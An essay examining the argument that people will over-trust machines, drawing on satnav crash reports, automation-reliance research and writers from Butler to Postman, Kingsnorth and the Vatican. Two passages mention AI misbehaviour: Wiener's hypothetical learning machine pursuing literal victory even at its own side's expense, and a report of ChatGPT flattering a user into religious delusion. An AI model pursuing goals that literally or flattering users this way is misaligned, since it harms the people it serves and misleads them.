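# The "worship of technology" argument: public distrust of machines and the evidence on trusting them over human judgement

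## What does the worship of technology argument claim?

The worship of technology argument is that people will give machines unwarranted authority, and should therefore hold on to human judgement. Novelists, scientists, theologians and social critics have made versions of it for more than a century, and the spread of artificial intelligence has given it a new audience. "Worship" is usually a metaphor for trust that no longer depends on how well the machine performs.

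In November 2023, for example, a woman driving near Milton Keynes, England, turned right too early, went the wrong way down an exit ramp and met another car head-on on the A5, a fast main road. Both drivers died. She appears to have been following spoken directions from a satellite navigation (satnav) app, according to *Tracey Haybittle*, the assistant coroner's report to navigation companies and the road operator, National Highways (Cummings, 2024). National Highways had by then narrowed the mouth of the ramp to one lane, put up very large No Entry signs and added signs telling drivers not to use satnav, but drivers kept making the turn. The maps on their screens were correct, but the spoken directions were easy to misunderstand. Apple and Google later agreed to amend their prompts and TomTom moved its own closer to the correct turning, according to the BBC's *Sat-nav companies make changes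 after fatal crash*, though Google said it was unclear whether its app had played any part.

This looks like blind faith in a voice in the car over a very large sign on the road, but the coroner's earlier report complicates that reading. *Amal Ahmed* (Cummings, 2023) describes an unlit junction with two original No Entry signs. One seemed to belong to a different road, and the other came into view only after a driver had made the turn. Police at the scene of the crash watched three more vehicles make the same mistake, and residents said it was very common. Some of those drivers might have made it even with a paper map. Neither report gives the number of drivers who heard the same instruction and went the right way.

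In February 2026 an Amazon driver followed GPS directions onto the Broomway, a tidal path across the Essex mudflats, and got stuck. The story ran in Britain, as The Independent's *Amazon delivery driver follows sat nav into Thames Estuary*, and in America, as The New York Times' *A Deadly Medieval Path in England Claims a Modern Victim* (2026). Such cases reach the newspapers because they are strange, while drivers who reach the right address go unreported. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) gathered 158 news reports of separate disasters involving navigation devices and warned that news coverage over-represents some kinds of incident. They also resisted blaming the drivers alone, finding that missing data about the road, such as its surface, contributed to more than 24% of the cases.

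### Four claims and a premise

The argument consists of four claims: people come to prefer a machine's verdict to their own or another person's (deference), they do so more than the machine's record justifies (excess), relying on machines weakens people's ability to judge (erosion), and it lets people and institutions avoid responsibility (evasion).

These do not always occur together. Someone who leaves long division to a calculator defers to it and gets rusty at long division, but the deference isn't excessive, because the calculator is right. A veteran navigator can follow a faulty instrument once without losing any skill. A manager who privately thinks the scheduling software is rubbish can still evade responsibility by telling the staff that "the system decided", while hardly deferring to the software.

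Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. To test the deference claim, researchers can give people the same advice from a machine and from a person, or show them a machine's answer that differs from their own, and see which they follow. To test the excess claim, researchers also need to know when the machine was wrong, because otherwise they can't tell whether people followed it too far. Erosion takes time to appear, so researchers have to switch the machine off after people have used it for months and check whether they can still do what they could do before, or what similar people without it can do. The evidence for evasion is mostly in institutions' records of who signed the decision, who had the power to overrule the machine, and who answered for it when it was wrong.

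The junction near Milton Keynes gives some support to the deference claim, since drivers kept making the turn despite signs warning them not to follow their satnavs. It gives much weaker support to the excess claim, because a satnav that is wrong at one junction and right at thousands deserves a good deal of trust. The drivers needed a reason to distrust it at this one turning, and enough time to notice that reason.

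The argument advises people to hold on to human judgement, but none of the four claims is enough to support that advice. The argument also needs the premise, which its proponents often leave unstated, that human judgement is the better guide. If people rely on a machine too much but would do even worse alone, telling them to trust themselves adds to the harm. The premise may well be true in some lines of work and not in others. The erosion claim partly avoids the need for this premise, because even if people judge less well than a machine, it is worth keeping them in practice if the machine sometimes breaks down. Someone may also hold a version of the premise that accuracy figures could not settle, for example that a person ought to decide a prison sentence even where a machine would decide it more accurately.

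### Trust and reliance

Trusting a machine is open to criticism only when the trust doesn't match how well the machine performs. Everyone trusts bridges, for example, and they are right to. Researchers who study cockpits, control rooms and factories have developed terms for mismatches between trust and performance.

Lee and See's 2004 review of this research, *Trust in automation*, defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what a system recommends or does. In their model, a person's beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, a pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, and a clerk may distrust a program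 but use it because the office has nothing else.

For this reason, surveys of trust are weak evidence about how much people rely on machines, and weaker evidence about whether they rely on them too much. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure how inclined people were to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores caught 53.4% of its failures and people with low scores caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

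Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Overtrust is more trust than that, and distrust is less. Lee and See add two properties that an overall level of trust would hide. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the machine can do. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment, rather than to the machine as a whole. The drivers near Milton Keynes may have had about the right trust in satnav generally but poor specificity, since at that junction they should have trusted the map over the voice. If "worship" means anything measurable, it would be something like a resolution of zero, where trust stays the same however much better or worse the machine gets.

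Lee and See treat faith as an ordinary part of trust in machines. They sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for), and they connect purpose with faith. They cite Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 field study of workers adapting to new technology, whose trust began with trial and error, moved on to an understanding of how the technology worked, and ended in faith. Workers who reached faith had usually been through the other two stages, so the worry about worship fits better with people who start with faith.

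An older scheme, from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), covers the people who design and buy machines as well as those who operate them. It distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means the operator chooses to switch the automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse means designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

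Disuse often follows false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of those to designers who ignored how rare the danger was. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off on one in a hundred flights without a fault. Over a thousand flights, crews will hear about eleven alarms, and about ten of them will be false. Crews that start to ignore the alarm are guilty of disuse, though understandably. Disuse can still do harm. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

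The worship argument places the fault in the believer's mind, so abuse is the category it is most likely to leave out. A worker who has to watch forty screens may seem to worship the technology when they simply have no time to check any of the screens.

Misuse includes automation bias, which is using a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself, and automation complacency, which is monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. Either can lead to a commission error, which is acting on the machine's wrong advice, or an omission error, which is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A driver who turns down an exit ramp because the satnav seemed to indicate it makes a commission error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, one of Lee and See's examples, made an omission error. They did not step in when their automated navigation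 system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground.

### One hundred cases

When a machine gives advice case by case, as many AI systems do, researchers can count how often people accept or reject it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "overreliance" to mean accepting wrong advice and "underreliance" to mean rejecting right advice. If a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, that person shows underreliance in 8 cases and overreliance in 15.

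| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Advice is wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Overreliance is 75%, because the person accepted 15 of the 20 wrong answers. Underreliance is 10%, because they rejected 8 of the 80 right ones. A researcher who published only the 75% would leave out the less alarming result. Another person might accept the same 15 wrong answers but only 40 of the right ones. Their overreliance would also be 75%, but their underreliance would be 50%. Someone who ignored the machine altogether would show no overreliance.

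The choice of denominator also affects how common the mistakes seem. Those 15 mistakes can be correctly described as 75% of the wrong advice, 17% of all the advice the person accepted or 15% of all the cases.

This person accepts 90% of the machine's right advice and 75% of its wrong advice, and so has only a modest ability to tell one from the other. The totals don't show this, because accepting 87% of the advice from a machine that is right 80% of the time seems close to calibrated. Raees and Papangelis treat the ability to tell right advice from wrong, together with acting on it, as the core of appropriate reliance, and they argue that measures of trust do not reveal it. They reviewed the literature from 2018 onwards and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. They left out several others that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people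 changed their minds. Agreement is a poor measure because a person who had already reached the same answer has not relied on the AI. To avoid this problem, most of the 22 studies asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice. The studies' measures still differ enough to make comparison hard, and 20 of the 22 tested novices, which limits what they can show about experienced professionals.

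If every case is a yes-or-no question, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer and rejecting right advice gives the wrong one. The person in the table then gets 77 cases right, 72 by accepting right advice and 5 by rejecting wrong advice. Accepting everything would have scored 80. So a person with 75% overreliance would have done better by relying on the machine more, because they rejected eight right answers and only five wrong ones. This score counts all mistakes as equal, which they often are not. One missed tumour may outweigh several needless biopsies. Matching the rate of acceptance to the machine's reliability without looking at the cases doesn't help either. Someone who accepted 80 of the 100 answers at random would, on average, accept 64 right ones and reject 4 wrong ones, for a score of 68.

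The table doesn't show how many cases the person would have got right alone, and the unstated premise depends on that number. If it is 70, the machine added seven correct answers, despite the overreliance. If it is 85, the machine did harm, and the advice to hold on to human judgement was good. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that across many experiments, people working with AI do better on average than people working alone, but often worse than whichever of the two does better alone. A joint score of 77, from a person who would get 70 and a machine that gets 80, would fit that pattern.

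## Who first argued that people would come to worship machines?

Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, gave an early version of the worship argument in an 1863 newspaper letter, reprinted in his collected *Canterbury Pieces*, and a longer one in a novel nine years later. *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is probably the first well-known story in which people pray to a machine. Most later authors were philosophers, scientists and critics who tried to explain why people would worship machines. The writers who made the argument famous had no data on how often machines gave good or bad advice.

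### Species or limbs?

Butler's letter applied Darwin's theory, then less than four years in print, to clocks and steam engines. He argued that machines had advanced much faster than any animal or plant, from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, and that people were in effect breeding them by keeping the useful ones. In time machines would become the superior race, and people would look up to them as a model of all that the best and wisest person could hope to be, since a machine feels no jealousy, avarice or guilt. Butler expected the machines to treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, and thought people would probably be better off.

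The humans in Butler's imagined future admire the machines because the machines really are better, so their deference is not excessive, and telling them to trust themselves would be bad advice. Butler objects, or pretends to object, to servitude. He calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun. But being unable to give something up is not enough to show servitude, since people in 1863 could not have given up farming either, and it would be odd to call them slaves to wheat.

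Butler, in *Erewhon* (1872), turned the letter into "The Book of the Machines", a treatise by a professor in an imaginary country. The professor persuades his fellow citizens to destroy all machinery that has been in use for less than 271 years. They settle on that limit after a long dispute over a kind of mangle popular with washerwomen, which is among the machines destroyed. His main argument is that people have become dependent on machines. If they lost all their machines and all their knowledge of mechanics, he says, they would be extinct in six weeks. He grants that machines need people in order to reproduce, but replies that red clover needs the bumblebee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He also argues that machines are turning from servants into masters by steps too small to notice. This comes nearest to the erosion claim, although the professor fears that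 people will lose the ability to survive without machines, rather than the ability to judge.

Butler himself was the first critic of the argument. In 1865 he sent the same newspaper a second piece, also in *Canterbury Pieces*, arguing that its "previous correspondent" had been wrong to treat machines as creatures with an identity of their own. He described them instead as extra limbs. A stick lengthens the arm, a pocket-book holds part of the memory, and a railway train is a giant foot that five hundred people can own at once. He also argued that human minds grew because human hands had things to handle. On this view, people with more machines are more capable, and the important division is between rich and poor, since the rich can afford more limbs.

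Both pieces start from Darwin and the same machines, but they reach opposite conclusions because one compares a machine to a species and the other compares it to an arm. Butler gives no reason in either piece for preferring its comparison, and he seems to have known this. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he denied that he had been laughing at Darwin and described the machine chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy".

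The comparison with limbs does not refute the claim that machines erode human abilities, because a man who relies on a pocket-book to remember things is in trouble when he loses it.

### From convenience to prayer

In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", everyone depends on a single machine, and it breaks down. Forster later described the story as a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's earlier utopias, which put a good deal of faith in science and planning.

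His heroine, Vashti, lives alone in a small underground room. At the press of a button, a worldwide system called the Machine supplies her with food, music, hot baths or conversation with any of several thousand acquaintances. She keeps the Book of the Machine on her reading-desk, a manual that tells her which button to press in any situation, and she has come to revere it because it works. One night she glances round in case somebody is watching, kisses the Book three times, and then looks up the times of the air-ships on page 1367.

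By then, people already depend heavily on the Machine. When they drop something in their rooms, the floor lifts it back to them. When a man drops his Book on the way to an air-ship, where the floor can't do this, he doesn't pick it up. He feels the muscles of his arm to see how they have failed him, and Vashti walks over the pages. Her son Kuno has trained his own muscles in secret and climbed out to the surface through an old ventilation shaft. His phrase "a way of my own" shocks her, because the Book gives no such way. He tells her that she is beginning to worship the Machine. She replies angrily that she worships nothing and that no religion is left.

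The authorities then abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, so nobody can check what lecturers say about it. One lecturer recommends ideas that are second-hand or, better, tenth-hand. People who had worshipped the Machine in private start to talk about their worship. They pray to whichever part impresses them most, but carefully avoid the word "religion".

By this point in the story, nobody can understand or mend the Machine. Each worker knows his own duties well but little about his neighbour's, and people serve the whole with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". Gasping sounds interrupt the recorded music, and the bath water begins to stink. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which forwards complaints in turn, including those about itself, and they eventually get used to the smell. Then beds fail to appear all over the world,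 and the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. People are reassured because the Apparatus has treated them so well in the past. Finally the communication system stops, followed by the light and the air. As the light fades, Vashti kisses the Book and presses one button after another.

The story contains the deference, excess and erosion claims, and the way the committees deflect complaints hints at evasion. Trust in the Machine becomes excessive only late in the story, because for generations the Machine fed and housed everybody and trusting it made sense. People go wrong when gasping noises start to interrupt the music and they trust the Machine as much as before. Their trust then has a resolution of zero, meaning that it doesn't change with the Machine's reliability, and this would give "worship" a measurable meaning.

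The story is weak as evidence because Forster decides when the Machine breaks. He also gives his characters only one machine, with no competitor or backup, and no way to leave. People who have alternatives often rely less on a machine when it is faulty, as crews do when they start to ignore an alarm that is usually false. Forster explains why his characters put up with the smell by saying that human beings had become subservient, but he only asserts this, and a sceptic would want him to show it.

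### Why would anyone revere a machine?

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant thinker, gave one explanation in *La Technique* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" he meant all the methods people have rationally developed for efficiency, including filing systems, advertising and police work as well as machines. He made the deference claim about whole societies, arguing that when one method measurably beats another, nobody really chooses between them any more and people just record the result.

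Ellul argued that technique removes the mystery from nature and, with it, people's belief in the old gods. But he thought people can't live without something sacred, so they come to revere technique itself, the very thing that destroyed what they used to hold sacred. Religious critics of AI still reason in much this way.

The second step depends on the premise that people can't do without the sacred, which Ellul asserts more than he argues for. The premise also makes the theory hard to test. If someone who kisses a manual is a worshipper, and so is someone who says she worships nothing, it isn't clear what a non-worshipper would look like. Forster can present Vashti as a worshipper despite her denial because his readers have seen her kiss the Book. Ellul had no comparable observation of the public, and no measure of how many people fitted his description.

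Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis and spent fourteen years in the United States, thought that people's feeling towards machines was closer to shame. His *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), or *The Obsolescence of the Human*, describes "Promethean shame", which Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, defines as what people feel on seeing the "embarrassingly high quality" of the objects they have made. They are ashamed of having been born rather than manufactured, and wish they could be repaired or replaced like parts. Most people see products in shops and had no hand in designing them, so the products are more likely to be what Anders, in a passage quoted by Desperado Philosophy, calls "proof of one's own insufficiency" than a source of pride.

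People who feel inferior to a machine have a reason to defer to it, since they will doubt their own judgement when the two disagree. Anders's example was General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea. As Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* retells it, an "electronic brain" took over MacArthur's strategic decisions, using whatever data people were able to feed it. In the usual account of his fall, which involves no computer, MacArthur quarrelled in public with President Truman over how to fight the war, and Truman dismissed him.

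Anders also wrote of a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. They can build a hydrogen bomb and bomb hundreds of thousands of people, but they can't picture or mourn the result. People may therefore hand too much to their machines because they have no sense of how much they are handing over, rather than simply because they admire them.

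It is difficult to say how widespread any of this was. Anders openly used exaggeration as one of his methods, according to Fuchs in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, so his descriptions can't serve as estimates. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, admires Anders but objects that describing a failing common to all humanity leaves out who owns the machines and who profits from them. Anders thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one, and he was probably right about the bomb. The class distinction makes more sense in factories, where a worker who strains to keep up with the assembly line may be ashamed of being slower than the machine or may just be afraid of the foreman.

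### Gadget worshipers

Ellul and Anders both described a condition that people fall into without meaning to. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, thought that some people had motives for it. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he warned that anyone who throws his responsibility onto a machine will find it coming back to him. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he described the kind of person who does this.

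Wiener's "gadget worshiper" is an engineer or an organiser of engineers, and Wiener expected to find the type under communism as well as capitalism. The gadget worshiper's first motive is impatience with human beings, who are slow, inaccurate and unpredictable. Wiener wrote that you can recognise such a man by the subordinates he picks, who are meek, hard-working and not much use once they stop taking his orders. He is delighted to learn that a machine can do part of their work. The machine is quick and dependable, and it never talks back or gives him a questioning look when his plans come close to being immoral.

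In Wiener's version, the boss worships the machine, and the people who work with it every day may have no faith in it at all. This covers some of what Parasuraman and Riley later called abuse. It also includes a harm that doesn't depend on accuracy, because even a machine that judges exactly as well as the subordinates it replaces leaves the boss with fewer people who might object.

The second motive is the desire to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it elsewhere. Wiener listed three places to put it: chance, superiors whose policies one cannot question, and a mechanical device that one cannot fully understand but which has a "presumed objectivity". He seems to have been the first of these writers to state the full evasion claim outright. Because nobody fully understands the device, nobody can easily check the decision, and because people presume it to be objective,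 few feel that they need to. People can see that a coin toss, though impartial, takes no account of the case, and they suspect that a superior, however knowledgeable, has interests of his own.

Wiener admitted that this motive is hard to prove in any particular case, and argued by analogy. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first. Firing squads get some blank cartridges among the live ones. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, said in his defence that he had followed his superiors' orders. Wiener predicted that the official who presses the button in the next atomic war will soothe his conscience in the same way.

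Only the last of these examples involves a machine, and it hadn't happened. The others are good evidence that people like to shed responsibility, but most readers would already have accepted that. The evasion claim also requires that machines make shedding responsibility easier or more common than superiors and committees already do, and Wiener's only support for this was his suggestion about objectivity. The sailors are also a doubtful example, because if they agree to draw lots, they have made a decision together, and a fairer one than letting the strongest choose. Handing a decision to a procedure is evasion only if nobody will take responsibility for choosing the procedure.

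### The two hundred pounds

A manager with neither of these motives could still end up with a disaster, because a machine carries out the instruction it was given even when somebody meant something else. Wiener illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which an old couple wish on a talisman for £200. A man from the factory then tells them that their son has died in an accident at work and that the company is offering them £200. Wiener wrote that magic is dangerous because it is "singularly literal-minded", and he expected the same of automation, above all of machines that learn. If programmers train a machine to win a war game under a conventional definition of victory, it will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless they have included survival in the definition. He thought that the United States and the Soviet Union might both be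 toying with using learning machines to decide when to launch their missiles.

Wiener also explained why people usually survive their careless wishes. They pursue a goal in stages, compare each result with what they expected, and turn back if something looks wrong. They lose that chance when they cannot inspect a machine until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over when he was heading for a tree. He also thought failsafe devices were not enough, because engineers can design them only for dangers that somebody has already recognised.

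This extends the excess claim to machines that make no mistakes. Counting a machine's right and wrong answers is a good test of whether to trust it only if somebody asked it the right question. The monkey's paw would have scored perfectly because the £200 did arrive, but a long record of such successes would have been a poor reason to trust it with another wish.

Wiener had published some of these warnings in the journal *Science* in 1960, and Arthur Samuel of IBM answered him there the same year. Wiener's main example of a learning machine in *God and Golem* is Samuel's own checkers program. It scored each possible move by features such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then changed the weight of each feature according to how past games had turned out. For a while it beat Samuel fairly consistently. Samuel nevertheless insisted that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will,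 and that apart from the odd malfunction nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

Wiener answered this objection in the book. He granted that it is true in one sense, but replied that the programmer has not foreseen all the machine's habits, and would easily beat it if he had. Wiener is more convincing on this point, because the monkey's paw can do harm without a will of its own. A machine that returns strictly what people put in is the literal-minded servant he worried about. On responsibility, though, Samuel's reply supports Wiener. If every purpose in the machine came from a person, then a person is always responsible for what it does and can't reasonably blame the machine's decision.

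Wiener wanted to divide work between people and computers according to what suits each. He was equally impatient with gadget worshipers and with people who saw only blasphemy in mechanical aids to thought. In medicine, he thought a machine could pick out things for the doctor to consider, but one that completed the diagnosis alone would sooner or later cause many deaths. In translation, an expert would correct the machine's attempts as a schoolteacher corrects a pupil's.

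Other writers in this tradition mostly assume that human judgement is worth keeping. Wiener argued that the brain can work with vague ideas, including those behind poems and paintings, that a computer of the time would have had to reject as formless. He limited this claim to the computers of his day, and allowed that a translating machine might eventually learn enough to need its teacher only for an occasional refresher course. Machines now translate and write verse on request, so his reason for valuing human judgement is much weaker than it was in 1964, even if there are others.

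His friends who played chess predicted that machines would reach master level in ten to twenty-five years and that people would then lose interest in the game. The program Belle reached master level in 1983, about on schedule, but people kept playing chess.

Wiener took an unusual view of the claim that machines would erode people's ability to think. He wrote that gadget-minded people hope machines will take over their difficult thinking, as an educated Greek slave might have done for a Roman master. He thought machines would instead demand more thinking, because the designer of a goal-seeking machine has to foresee problems that someone doing the job himself could deal with as they came up. He saw less danger in people losing the ability to think than in their expecting a rest just when the work was getting harder.

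### What should a computer not decide?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found something like worship among ordinary users of ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that could imitate a psychotherapist in typed conversation. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, rearranged the words by fixed rules and returned them as a question or an invitation to go on. If somebody mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about the family.

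In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, tried it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. When he suggested saving and examining people's conversations with it, they accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. Some psychiatrists proposed that such a program could one day treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking" in quite normal people.

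The stories don't fully support the word "delusional". People want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking that the diary understands them. The secretary may have believed that ELIZA understood her, or she may have found it useful to put something into words and not wanted her boss to read it. Weizenbaum doesn't report asking her. The psychiatrists are better evidence that people credited ELIZA with too much, because they made a definite proposal about patients based on a program that rearranged sentences.

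Weizenbaum's other argument was about which decisions people should hand over to computers. A computer can decide by calculation, he wrote, but choosing takes judgement, which comes from having lived a human life. He drew two conclusions from this, without always separating them. The first is that people should not yet give computers tasks that need wisdom, because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise. That reason would no longer apply if someone learned how. The second is that some tasks, such as judging in court and psychotherapy, belong to human beings however capable computers become. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had once asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum called it obscene even to ask the question.

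McCarthy replied in a review titled "An Unreasonable Book". He called the book moralistic and incoherent, and warned that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse. He wrote that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people, though he thought computer science wasn't up to it. The two men therefore agreed that the machines of 1976 could not do the job. They disagreed about whether using a capable machine would be right, and no trial could have settled that, because Weizenbaum's second conclusion does not depend on how the patients fare.

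Weizenbaum also explained how a device becomes one that nobody fully understands. Wiener had mentioned such devices only in passing. Teams of programmers write a large system over many years, patch it, and leave. Eventually no single person knows why it produces the answers it does, but the institution keeps acting on them. People there can evade responsibility without any bad motive, because they may look honestly for whoever is responsible and not find anyone.

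### "The computer has determined"

Neil Postman, a media critic at New York University, combined most of these ideas in *Technopoly* (1992). The title is his name for a culture that "seeks its authorization in technology", finds its satisfactions in technology and takes its orders from it. He thought the United States had become one. In his account, families, schools and churches had once helped people decide which information mattered, but they lost their authority when there was too much information for them to sort. People turned to experts, statistics and computers instead. Postman's claim is about deference, and unlike Ellul, he gave a cause that a historian could investigate.

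The erosion claim is much older than machinery. In his opening chapter, Postman retells the story from Plato's *Phaedrus* of King Thamus, who refuses to admire the invention of writing because he thinks people who rely on it will stop exercising their memories. Postman thought Thamus was right about the loss but wrong to leave out the gains. He still spent most of the book on losses, reasoning that technology already had plenty of admirers.

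Postman was blunter than Wiener about how people evade responsibility. He wrote that when an official tells someone "The computer has determined", the phrase serves the purpose that "It is God's will" once served. Like Wiener, he used Eichmann as the model of an official who takes responsibility only for the efficiency of his own part of the system. He guessed, without explaining the figure, that people in America give Eichmann's answer five thousand times a day.

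Postman ran an informal experiment in which he asked colleagues whether they had seen that morning's newspaper. If they had not, he told them about a scientific finding he had made up, such as that jogging lowers intelligence. Most believed him, or at least did not disbelieve him. He took this as a sign that people will now accept almost anything presented as research. But he never attributed similar claims to a neighbour or a horoscope, so there is no way to tell whether his colleagues believed him because he cited science or were just being polite.

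## How is the argument made about AI today?

A few people worship AI, or say they intend to. Many more writers use worship as a comparison, and some of the most careful warnings about depending on machines don't mention it at all. Counting the people who literally worship AI would be very little help in judging whether millions of others trust computers too much.

### Who literally worships AI?

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who made a fortune from self-driving cars, set out to found a church called Way of the Future. Barbour, in *Technology will never be a god*, quotes its aim to "develop and promote the realisation of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". According to Barbour, Levandowski thought people should start worshipping this god before it existed, because that might be the only way to escape its anger when it arrived.

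This is closer to appeasement than to trust. Someone can try to win a future machine's favor without taking advice from a present one, so the church is poor evidence for the claim that people defer to machines. It also seems to have been small. Levandowski, its founder, closed it after a few years, and when he revived it in 2023 he told Bloomberg that a couple of thousand people were involved. No independent count seems to exist.

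Other people start worshipping a chatbot on their own, by talking to it. In May 2025 Rolling Stone collected accounts from people whose partners or relatives had come to see ChatGPT as a source of divine revelation. One woman said her partner had told her that the chatbot was teaching him to talk to God, then that it was God, and then that he was God himself. She said he listened to it over her. This fits the deference and excess claims well, because he trusted a machine over a person on a subject where the machine had no track record. But the chatbot had also been telling him that his ideas were wonderful, so it is hard to say whether he was deferring to its judgement or enjoying its praise.

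Nobody knows how many such people there are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be several hundred thousand people. That figure covers every kind of delusion, though, and leaves out people who revere a chatbot but are otherwise well.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied a much milder habit in her 2020 article "Blessed by the algorithm". People post that phrase when a platform shows them something they like, spreads their work widely or sends them a good job. Singler takes it as a sign that people think about AI in an implicitly religious way, and as evidence against the theory that technological progress makes societies secular. The posts are weaker evidence of what anyone believes, since people also thank the parking gods without believing in them. A delivery driver whose income depends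 on a hidden ranking may talk about blessings because he can't see or question the algorithm, and he might abolish it if he could.

### An idol that talks

Christian writers have an older word, idolatry, for treating a made object as a god, and they often apply it to people who would deny worshipping anything. In January 2025 Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education. It warns that people who have drifted away from God may turn to AI for meaning, and that AI may prove "more seductive than traditional idols" because it can speak, or seems to, unlike the idols in the Psalms, which had mouths but could not speak. Since human beings designed AI, produced the material it learned from and keep it running, the note concludes that people who worship it are really worshipping humanity and have become slaves to their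 own work.

The claim about speech is psychological and has some support. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to be alone with ELIZA, which only rearranged sentences, and she probably wouldn't have wanted privacy with a machine that didn't converse. The claim about idolatry is theological, so no measurement of AI's performance bears on it, and even an AI that was always right would be an idol to anyone who treated it as a god. "Excess" here means more honour than any made object can deserve, rather than more trust than the machine's record supports.

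Most of the note deals with ordinary problems, and a reader who doesn't believe in God could accept much of it. The Vatican holds that people who act on an AI's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated to it, and should avoid relying on it too much for their decisions. It warns that current uses of AI can deskill workers. It also quotes the Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy of human beings to transfer their responsibility to a machine.

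It quotes Francis in urging caution about letting algorithms judge people by their characteristics and past behaviour. One reason is that the data may carry society's prejudices, which better data might correct. Another is that an algorithm may leave no room for mercy, or for the hope that a person will change. A more accurate forecast of who will commit another crime would not answer this second worry. The worry therefore supplies the argument's missing premise, that human judgement is worth keeping whether or not it is more accurate. But it assumes that human officials are merciful, and some are not.

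Francis's successor returned to the subject in an encyclical, a papal letter that carries more authority than a departmental note. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. *Antiqua et Nova* had welcomed technology's cures for old evils but denied that technology is neutral, because products reflect the worldview of the people who make and use them.

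Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and convert to Orthodox Christianity, is much more hostile. In Plough's *Six Ways to Resist the Machine* (2025), he argues that the West never stopped being religious but replaced its old god with a new one, the Machine, and disguised the worship as the pursuit of material gain. He uses "the Machine" to mean a way of seeing that treats people as cogwheels and the earth as a mechanism to take apart, and he regards phones and computers as only its outward signs. His view is close to Ellul's, and he quotes with approval Ellul's advice to give modern civilisation "the slip".

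It is hard to tell how literally Kingsnorth means "god". In a 2023 essay, he responded to a remark by the journalist Ezra Klein that many AI developers feel a responsibility to "usher" a new form of intelligence into the world by asking who was being ushered. He then described the occultist Rudolf Steiner's theory that a demon called Ahriman would take physical form at about this time. Kingsnorth said that he did not accept Steiner's theology, but that it seemed obvious to him that something was being ushered in. But the verb doesn't imply that the thing being ushered in already exists, since people also talk about ushering in a new year.

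Kingsnorth's practical advice doesn't depend on the existence of a demon. He recommends a technological form of *askesis*, the self-discipline of Christian monks, in which each person sets limits, keeps to them and accepts the inconvenience. His own limits rule out smartphones, QR codes and satnavs. For people who think moderation is not enough, he suggests smashing the phone with a hammer. Such rules probably do protect skills from erosion, because a driver who never uses a satnav has to keep reading maps. They are less useful for judging when a machine is right. Kingsnorth proposes testing a technology by whom it serves, but that test doesn't settle whether it is accurate, since a satnav that serves its owner can still direct him up an exit ramp.

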